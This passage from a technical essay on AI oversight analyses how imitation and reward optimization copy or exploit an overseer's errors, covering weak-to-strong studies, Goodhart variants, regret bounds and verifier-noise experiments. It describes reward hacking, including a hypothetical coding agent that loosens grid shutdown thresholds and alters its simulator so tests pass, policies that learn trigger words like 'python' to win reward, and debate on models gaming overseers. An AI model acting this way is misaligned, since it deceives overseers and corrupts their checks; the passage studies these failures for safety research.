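where $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the highest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose among. The older guarantee has an additional factor of $H$. The improvement comes from comparing whole sequences: if the policy has only a small chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a sequence, slips have little opportunity to compound. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the policy's loss relative to the highest possible reward.

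This result makes compounding look less inevitable, but it depends on several conditions. The learner must share parameters across steps, as language models do, or the number of policies to choose among grows with the length of the task. If the expert's behavior varies, as it does when people write, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length in the worst case. The analysis also assumes that the learner can represent the expert, while Christiano's capacity argument is about overseers that the learner can't represent.

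### How many of the overseer's mistakes survive copying

An imitator also copies the mistakes the overseer does make, about as often as the overseer makes them. Foster and colleagues prove that more demonstrations bring the policy closer to the expert, whether or not the expert is any good, as long as the policy can represent the expert. The block-stacking robot can't represent its overseer, so a failure rate of 5% becomes 100%.

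An imitating policy can avoid an overseer's random mistakes by always giving the most probable answer, but this doesn't remove systematic ones. Suppose an overseer has a 10% chance of slipping on any question. A policy that samples from its copy of the overseer's answer distribution is wrong 10% of the time, while one that always gives the most probable answer is almost never wrong. Now suppose the overseer instead gets one kind of question wrong every time, and this kind makes up 10% of the total. The most probable answer to such a question is the mistake itself, so both policies are wrong 10% of the time.

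A policy that already knows better may nevertheless fail to pick up even a consistent mistake. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with OpenAI models as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered,

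$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the larger model could reach 80%, a student that scores 70% has a PGR of 0.5. A student that copies the supervisor exactly has a PGR of zero.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
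| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT responses | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, so a student with knowledge of its own can surpass the supervisor it imitates. But the students still copied errors. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, and the students often agreed noticeably more than that. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the supervisor's errors. On the preference task, stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by about five percentage points, but finding that point required the correct labels.

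Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions reduced the copying further. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may be too easy. A small model's errors may be unfamiliar to a large one, whereas a future system will probably represent in detail how people think, including where they go wrong, which could make human errors much easier to copy.

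Later work has tried to explain why students do not copy everything. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used experiments on 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks to examine whether the two models in each pair had different knowledge.

The gains depended on the supervisor's accuracy and on how much its knowledge complemented the student's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sets out the competing theories and considers the number of examples the supervisor labels, in addition to greater capacity, stronger regularization and early stopping. In the simplified networks studied in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a student that stops training in time learns the useful part of the supervisor's predictions and is barely affected by the rest.

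Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simple student that fits a fixed set of features by least squares. Split the supervisor's error into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that it can't, and let $A$ be the error the student would have even with correct labels. The mean squared errors are then

$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } A + \|e_\parallel\|^2.$$

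The student inherits all of $e_\parallel$ and none of $e_\perp$, so it beats the supervisor when $\|e_\perp\|^2$ is larger than $A$. In one example, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on which errors it can represent. Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabeled data can always distinguish such cases. Telling them apart then requires some correct answers, which may be unavailable when the overseer is the best available judge.

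Better training methods have closed most of the gap in at least one setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days. Several of their methods gave less weight to weak labels that conflicted with the strong model's own judgments. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so correct answers guided their search. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, the improvement was half a point, within the noise.

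Directly copying a less capable model can also make a strong model worse. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that copying holds the student to the less capable policy and damages general abilities the student already has. The paper proposes taking the difference between a stronger and a weaker small model and applying it to the student, so the student learns a direction of improvement instead of the small model's behavior.

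### Why Hubinger remains wary of rewards

Despite these limits, Hubinger is more skeptical than Christiano of relaxing the supervised setting, for a reason that came up in an exchange with Wei Dai. If a model learns its answers by imitation, and rewards serve only to make its reasoning transparent to the overseer, the model can game only the transparency check. If rewards also shape the answers, the model could exploit any flaw in how the overseer evaluates them. Wei Dai thought this was a much harder problem because there could be so many kinds of flaw, and Hubinger mostly agreed.

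However, imitation doesn't determine what goals the trained model has. A model might give the overseer's answers throughout training because it aims to answer as the overseer would, or because doing so serves some other goal. Hubinger expects that many models with their own goals would benefit from gaming the overseer, even if training never rewarded it, and therefore wants a general way to stop models from trying, such as myopia or corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction). Christiano agreed that supervised learning would still require an overseer that understands what the model knows, to guard against sophisticated reasoning inside the model.

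In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced supervised learner trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 argument about deceptive models. They reject all six. Their conclusion is about imitating people and may not apply to an amplified overseer that searches for high-scoring answers.

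## How does optimization turn a rare mistake into the usual answer?

A policy can exploit an overseer's flaws without looking for them. Ordinary reward optimization can turn a mistake that the starting policy makes once in 1,000 answers into the usual answer, if the overseer scores the mistake highly enough.

### A mistake that scores too well

Suppose the starting policy has three possible answers to a question. It gives a good answer 50% of the time, a poor one 49.9% of the time and a worthless one 0.1% of the time. The overseer correctly scores the good answer 1 and the poor answer 0. The worthless answer also deserves 0, but something about it impresses the overseer, who gives it 1.5.

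An overseer who writes answers might give the worthless answer by mistake once in 1,000 times. A policy that imitates this overseer perfectly makes the same mistake equally often, however long training continues.

Reward optimization with a KL penalty instead maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$ gives that worth, and for some constant $c$,

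$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta = c.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives Lambert's formula for the best policy,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt of the starting policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the good answer's probability by about 22,000 and the worthless answer's by about 3.3 million, before the division by $Z$.

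| $\beta$ | Good answer | Poor answer | Worthless answer | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 77% | under 0.01% | 23% | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| 0.05 | 2% | almost none | 98% | 1.49 | 6.66 |

The average score rises steadily down the table. The true reward, which here is the good answer's share, peaks at 97% when $\beta$ is about 0.22 and then collapses. At first, the good answer gains share by replacing poor answers. Once those are gone, the score can rise further only if the worthless answer replaces the good one.

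The worthless answer overtakes the good one when

$$\beta < \frac{r_{\text{worthless}} - r_{\text{good}}}{\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{good})/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{worthless})\big)} = \frac{0.5}{\log 500} \approx 0.08.$$

Rarity is weak protection against a mistake that scores well, because the starting probabilities affect the threshold only through a logarithm. If the worthless answer were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the threshold would still be 0.038. Lowering its score from 1.5 to 1.25 instead would help about as much, giving a threshold of 0.040.

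*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) compares the best policy for a true reward with the best policy for an imperfect one, and their ratio includes the factor $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$. If the worthless answer were correctly scored 0, its share at $\beta = 0.1$ would be about one in 11 million instead of 23%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a part that tracks whether an answer is acceptable and a spurious part, and the tilt amplifies both. In a small example from the paper, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

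### Drawing many answers and keeping the best

Best-of-$n$ reaches the same mistake without changing the policy. The worthless answer has the highest score, so it wins whenever it appears among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.999^n.$$

The chance of drawing the mistake at least once is 1% for 10 draws, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The good answer wins most often at nine or ten draws, about 99% of the time, but only 37% of the time at 1,000.

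Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores. The worthless answer would win just as often with a score of 1.01, whereas under a KL penalty such a small advantage would matter only at a very low $\beta$. But best-of-$n$ is better protected against rare mistakes. It would need about a million draws to pick a one-in-a-million mistake 63% of the time. The difference disappears as the KL penalty approaches zero, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the policy that always gives the top-scoring answer as the limit of the tilted policies.

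### The route that training takes

Training would end at the tilted policy if it found the exact optimum, but gradient training may take a long, indirect route there. It pushes each answer in proportion to how often the policy gives it. At the start of the example, the push on the good answer is about 250 times as strong as the push on the worthless one.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a similar case. The starting policy gives the second-best response twice the probability of the best one and divides the rest equally among responses that score zero. As training lowers the probability of the zero-scoring responses, the second-best response becomes far more likely than the best. The policy then almost never samples the best response, although its average reward has risen throughout training.

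In the worked example, the worthless response scores highest, so the detour helps. With exact gradient steps and no KL penalty, the worthless answer's share would fall to roughly one in 75,000 before it began to recover. A training run that drew far fewer than 75,000 answers to the question would probably not see it again and would settle on the good answer. The incentive to give the worthless answer would remain, but training would not have acted on it. Best-of-$n$ doesn't provide this protection, because it keeps sampling from the starting policy.

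### When a random slip becomes a fixed target

An overseer's mistakes can look random in that no topic, length or style predicts them. Optimization can use such a mistake only if the overseer would make it again when judging the same output.

Suppose there are 1,000 worthless answers, and a judge mistakenly gives a worthless answer 1.5 instead of 0 in one of every 1,000 judgments. If the errors are independent from one judgment to the next, each worthless answer scores 0.0015 on average. Training occasionally reinforces one that was scored 1.5, but later judgments undo the effect, and on average training makes all 1,000 less likely.

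Suppose developers train a reward model on these judgments and it learns one of their mistakes. A reward model always gives the same text the same score, so one of the 1,000 answers now scores 1.5 whenever the policy produces it. A person who always judged the same text the same way would have the same effect. The error rate across the 1,000 answers is still one in 1,000, so an accuracy test that scored each answer once couldn't distinguish the reward model from the earlier judge. But training makes the policy produce high-scoring answers more often, and this answer gets its mistaken high score every time.

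Best-of-$n$ can also pick an answer because of a fresh slip, since it judges each answer only once. With 1,000 draws, it would often find a poor answer that got a high score by chance. Having the judge score the winner again would usually expose a fresh slip, but rerunning the reward model would return the same 1.5.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can destroy its connection to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies all four to reward models.

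In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are better than average, but by less than their height suggests.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs into a range where the old relationship between reward and quality no longer holds. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the comparisons used to train a reward model, so the model learns to favor length. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in those comparisons, where extra length no longer improves them.

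Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the break to an action by whoever regulates the system. In Gao and colleagues' example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may use length as a sign of quality. But making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals causes the collapse, as when a policy deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their trends might not hold once models could.

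The worthless answer is closest to the extremal kind. A sample of 100 outputs from the starting policy would have about a 90% chance of containing no worthless answers, and a reward model trained on a sample without one would have to extrapolate to score one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization generally moves a policy toward outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator is least reliable.

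### Noise alone does not make results worse

Noise reduces the benefit of optimization but doesn't necessarily reverse it. Let $X$ be an output's true reward, $Z$ an independent error and $\hat X = X + Z$ the proxy. If both $X$ and $Z$ follow a normal distribution, Gao and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

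Suppose the true reward and the error both average zero, with variances of 1 and 0.25. An output with a proxy score of 3 then has an expected true reward of 2.4. If the error's variance rises to 1, the expected true reward falls to 1.5. In both cases a higher score still means a better output on average, because the expected true reward is always a positive fraction of the score.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the true reward rise and then fall as they optimized harder. Either the errors did not fit the formula's assumptions or something other than regressional Goodhart caused the fall. They thought the main cause was extremal Goodhart. Their analysis suggests that periodically retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons would reduce extremal Goodhart but leave regressional Goodhart unchanged.

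### Errors with heavy tails

Even independent errors can make optimization fail if extreme ones are common enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same kind of measure, the sum of a goal and an error. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

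Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty prevents this. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t>0.$$

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that when a proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the starting policy. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

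Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$. The starting policy then exceeds 1,000 once in a million outputs. Raising that to once in 100 adds about 10 points or more to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.08 from the starting policy. Making scores above 100,000 occur once in 10,000 outputs also adds at least about 10 points, but at a divergence of only about 0.001. The same gain therefore requires less divergence when it comes from rarer, more extreme scores. With a normal distribution, extreme scores are so improbable that the same gain requires more divergence as the scores become more extreme.

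If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. The worked example breaks two of these conditions. Its true reward has an upper limit, because no answer is better than the good one, and its error is not independent of the true reward, because the largest error falls on a worthless answer.

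The assumption that a proxy's error is independent of true quality is hard to replace with a weaker one. Kwa and colleagues consider a proxy whose error averages zero at every level of true quality, but only outputs within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. Very high proxy scores then belong almost entirely to middling outputs, because error can raise only their scores. Selecting harder no longer raises true quality without limit, even though the errors are unbiased and light-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a formal account of Goodhart's law that doesn't assume independence.

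Kwa and colleagues also scored text with two open reward models. The scores were roughly normally distributed, both for 30,000 random token sequences scored by one model and for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model and scored by the other. A separate search for high-scoring sequences found only text that the chat model would almost never produce. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of about 13.

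So heavy tails probably weren't the problem with these two reward models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the falls Gao and colleagues measured came from dependence, since optimizing for high error may bring out features people dislike. If so, a light-tailed score distribution is not enough to make a reward model safe to optimize.

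### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on outputs similar to its training data. In the worked example, such a test would go very well. The overseer's scores are right for 99.9% of the starting policy's outputs, and the mean squared error is only

$$\varepsilon^2 = 0.001 \times 1.5^2 = 0.00225.$$

A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer gets a true reward of 0, when it could have had 1. A policy's regret is the difference between the best available true reward and the true reward it gets. The average error is small because it is calculated over the starting policy's outputs, while the regret depends on the new policy's outputs.

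Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect the two with a quantity called coverage:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

For a policy that always gives the same answer, coverage is one divided by that answer's starting probability, the form that *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses. It is 2 for the good answer and 1,000 for the worthless one, so a higher number means that the starting policy covers the answer less well. The average size of the scoring error under a policy $\pi$ can be at most

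$$\sqrt{C^\pi\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

This limit is 0.07 for the good answer, so an accurate test result gives real assurance. For the worthless answer it is 1.5, which equals the overseer's error.

No clever algorithm can remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing outputs with an imperfect reward model, and any coverage $C^\star$ of at least 16 that the starting policy allows, there is a case in which

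$$\text{regret} \;\ge\; \tfrac14\sqrt{C^\star\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the worst case, a typical error of 0.01 and a coverage of 10,000 lead to a regret of at least 0.25. Real reward models may do better, but low average error alone does not guarantee low regret.

For best-of-$n$, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret that is, up to constants and logarithms, the sum of two terms:

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C^{\pi^\star}}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

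Here $\pi^\star$ is the policy to match and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. $C^{\pi^\star}/n$ shrinks with more draws because they are more likely to include a good output. $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$ grows because more draws also include more rare outputs, where errors can go unnoticed. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which regret does grow as $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, so drawing more outputs can make the result worse. The best $n$ depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, and developers may know neither for a particular prompt.

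### How much would a safe reward have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, with a very capable agent, it becomes impractical to correct an overseer's mistakes one at a time until nothing worthless scores well. Their example is a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. The agent lowers the outage count by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can forbid both tricks after discovering them, but can't list every possible trick in advance.

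Marklund and colleagues' theory covers objectives that depend only on outcomes, which they call consequentialist. One baseline is a policy that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. It is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with untrained controls that falls over and lies there. The other baseline is a superintelligent agent pursuing an arbitrary goal, which would rearrange the world to suit that goal, probably with much worse results. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two baselines.

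If $r^*$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the proxy, avoiding catastrophe on average requires

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

The left side is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $v$ is slightly above the value an agent would achieve with an arbitrary goal. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome. If it is low, naming one safe outcome won't help much because the agent probably couldn't bring it about, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

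With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ at one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. A comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so collecting that much from comparisons alone would take more than 2,000 times the million preference pairs in the Tülu 3 recipe. But a reward model that starts out as a language model has already been trained on far more than 290 megabytes of text. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they think that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes and that the list could run to millions or billions of outcomes.

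The formula also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, whereas a reward model is meant to generalize from some outcomes to others. A second theorem assumes that values carry over perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits would remain enormous, because outcomes in the same group tend to be attainable together. This is plausible for minor variations, but less so if people's preferences follow broad rules that apply across very different outcomes. The argument therefore depends on how far a reward model can generalize, which the theorems don't establish.

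Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy carrying very little information can still help if optimization is weak enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They use the same tilt as the worked example, starting from harmless, uninformed policies. The result matches the table, where a flawed score improves the answers until $\beta$ gets too low.

The theory does not cover imitation, where actions are judged instead of outcomes. An overseer who scores an answer before anyone acts on it is also judging an action, so the theorems don't apply directly to approval-based amplification either. The worked example shows that scoring actions can still go wrong. The theory also assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn people's preferences during training as one way to avoid the problem.

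### Can anyone catch the mistake in time?

Wei Dai worried that long training would find an amplified overseer's flaws through a feedback loop. Once training samples an answer that triggers a flaw, the update makes that answer more likely, so it is sampled and reinforced more often. Saunders saw two possible defenses. The overseer could put more effort into evaluating each new answer as training went on, so that it never accepted a flawed one, or it could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. Saunders thought nobody had yet achieved either.

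Christiano hoped that an overseer smarter than the model, with some view of its thinking, would notice the model planning an attack. Wei Dai replied that there might be no plan to notice. The model could be thinking about something unrelated that happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluation, simply because training rewarded that thinking. The search for the flaw would then happen during training rather than in the model's reasoning.

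Hubinger took the concern seriously and proposed inspecting the models that training produces along the way. Suppose an attack needs at least $r$ training steps to develop. An amplified version of an earlier, trusted model could examine the later models before the attack was complete, and developers could then retrain from a point before the attack began. The overseer could refuse to approve any model it didn't understand, so it would not have to recognize every attack. Hubinger also expected the worst attacks to come from the model, since the training process is less intelligent than the model.

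Wei Dai answered that even a crude process would eventually find every attack if it had enough computing power, and that future training methods might be less crude. Hubinger replied that training would still be slow and continuous, so some earlier model could always oversee the current one. He would be fairly surprised if future methods were not smooth in this way. Wei Dai was less sure, because people sometimes jump straight to a solution, and a training algorithm might learn to recognize where its updates were heading and jump there directly.

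The worked example supports Wei Dai's central claim. The worthless answer takes over even though the example contains only three fixed answers and a formula, with no reasoning or intent. But the claim that training will eventually find every flaw is too strong for any real run, because training reinforces only the answers it samples. The worthless answer's share can fall to one in 75,000 before it recovers. A flaw with an even rarer trigger might never turn up, unless partial versions of it also score well and lead training toward it.

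The worthless answer's share passes through 2.4% and 23% before reaching 98%. This continuity helps Hubinger's case because it gives an inspector time to find the answer, but the inspector still has to recognize it as worthless. The original overseer would score it 1.5 again and conclude that training was going well. Hubinger's inspector needs information that the score doesn't contain, such as a view of the model's internal reasoning, and Hubinger acknowledged that what the inspector should look for was still a very open question. An early inspection could also be falsely reassuring if it came while the worthless answer was still becoming rarer.

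The change can also be sudden. *Embedded Agency* warns that extremal Goodhart involves a sharp change in behavior as a system scales up, which makes it harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues found smooth trends in their experiments but thought adversarial Goodhart might bring abrupt changes. Best-of-$n$ produces no intermediate models to inspect. A developer who raises $n$ from 10 to 1,000 increases the chance of selecting the worthless answer from 1% to 63% in one step.

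## Which of an overseer's errors can be exploited?

The worthless answer in the worked example takes over because the overseer overrates it every time. A policy can't exploit many other errors in this way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training against automatic checks, such as software tests, comparisons with a known answer, and language models acting as judges. It concludes that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

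### Errors that only weaken the signal

Suppose the true reward $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A false positive gives an incorrect answer the reward, and a false negative withholds it from a correct one. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the overseer accepts an incorrect answer, and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If nothing else about an answer affects these probabilities, the overseer's score $\tilde r$ averages

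$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

Training subtracts a baseline from the scores, which removes the constant $\rho^+$. What remains is the true reward multiplied by

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

Suppose an overseer has a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1. Correct answers then score 0.9 on average and incorrect ones 0.2. If the policy is right half the time, the mean score is 0.55, so correct answers average 0.35 above the mean and incorrect ones 0.35 below it. With a perfect overseer, both distances would be 0.5. The errors therefore reduce the average training signal to 70% of its size without changing its direction. GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which again changes only the signal's size.

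If $J$ is zero, correct and incorrect answers score the same on average, so the scores provide no training signal. If $J$ is negative, incorrect answers score higher and training makes the policy worse. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation broadly fit this pattern, although false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$. At $J = 0.3$, the final score was 14.6 when false positives were more common and 16.0 when false negatives were, compared with 20.8 without errors.

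Some policies also tolerate random errors much better than others. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the overseer gave reversed scores on 40% of questions, so $J$ was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct scores. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with reversed scores on 30% of questions, where $J$ is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

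### Noise that changes at every encounter

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, looked at how the arrangement of random errors affects training. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs for 374 problems, each with three tests, and rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, which gave a grid of 48 passes and failures. Plesner and colleagues then reversed some of these results in one of four patterns:

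- single results, each independently of the others
- all three results for a program
- one test's results for all 16 programs
- the whole grid at once

They drew the noise afresh each time the policy returned to a problem. Most of their runs used the whole-grid pattern, with these average scores on 90 held-out problems late in training:

| Chance of reversing the grid | $J$ | Score under correct tests |
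|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 |

The untrained model scored 0.487. Each setting had only three to six runs, so the small differences are uncertain. At 20% noise, for example, the 95% interval for the difference from clean training runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

Reversing a whole grid reverses every push. If this happens with probability $p$, the average push is $(1-p)-p = 1-2p$ times the correct one, and $1-2p$ is also the value of $J$. In practice this scaling is only approximate, because GRPO limits each step.

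At the same rate, noise that affected each of the 16 programs separately did more harm than noise that affected them all alike. At 10%, the best scores were about 0.89 for the two noise patterns that treated all programs alike, and 0.864 and 0.854 for the two that didn't. Separate errors can change which program in a group looks best. However, most of these settings were run only once or twice.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. They did only one training run per judge, so the cause is uncertain, but a judge model's errors are not drawn at random each time it judges a program. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their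 controlled noise does not model persistent blind spots. In their experiments, an imperfect overseer was good enough when its errors averaged out.

### Errors with a trigger

Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if a property of the output, such as its format or a keyword, triggers it. A policy can exploit a systematic false positive if it can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A policy can also learn to avoid the trigger of a systematic false negative. It can't learn to exploit or avoid random errors, because no property of the output triggers them.

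Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors of both kinds in an otherwise perfect overseer. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. They trained two models for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each. The models started out getting 21% and 16% of problems right. Afterwards, their accuracy on 500 fresh problems was as follows:

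| Overseer's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
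| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues classify the first three kinds of error as delays, although OLMo3-7B was still 13 points behind after 500 steps when the overseer rejected half its right answers. With the formatting rule, the policy learned normally once it dropped the offending mark. Even an overseer that rejected every answer in English only delayed training: Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive text that caused the language detector to make mistakes. But a policy can't get around the false negatives if an overseer rejects all answers in some domain, because it then has nothing to learn from there.

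The rule that accepted approximate answers and the one that accepted "Certainly" limited how much training could improve the policy. By about step 50, the overseer was accepting nearly every approximate answer. When all four attempts at a problem get full marks, none scores above the mean, so training gives the policy no signal to become more exact.

With "python", the policy learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result. It stopped working through the sum, and its accuracy collapsed. A shorter test on a 32-billion-parameter model produced the same three outcomes.

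### What separates a cap from a collapse

"Certainly" and "python" are equally irrelevant to arithmetic, but they belong to different ways of answering. The policy tended to put "Certainly" in front of a worked solution, while "python" came with imitation code. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t} A^*(y).$$

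Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ measures how far an output's true reward is above or below the average for the same problem. A positive $C(t)$ means outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest.

They then trained a separate model for each of 51 short phrases, with an overseer that accepted anything containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

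| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

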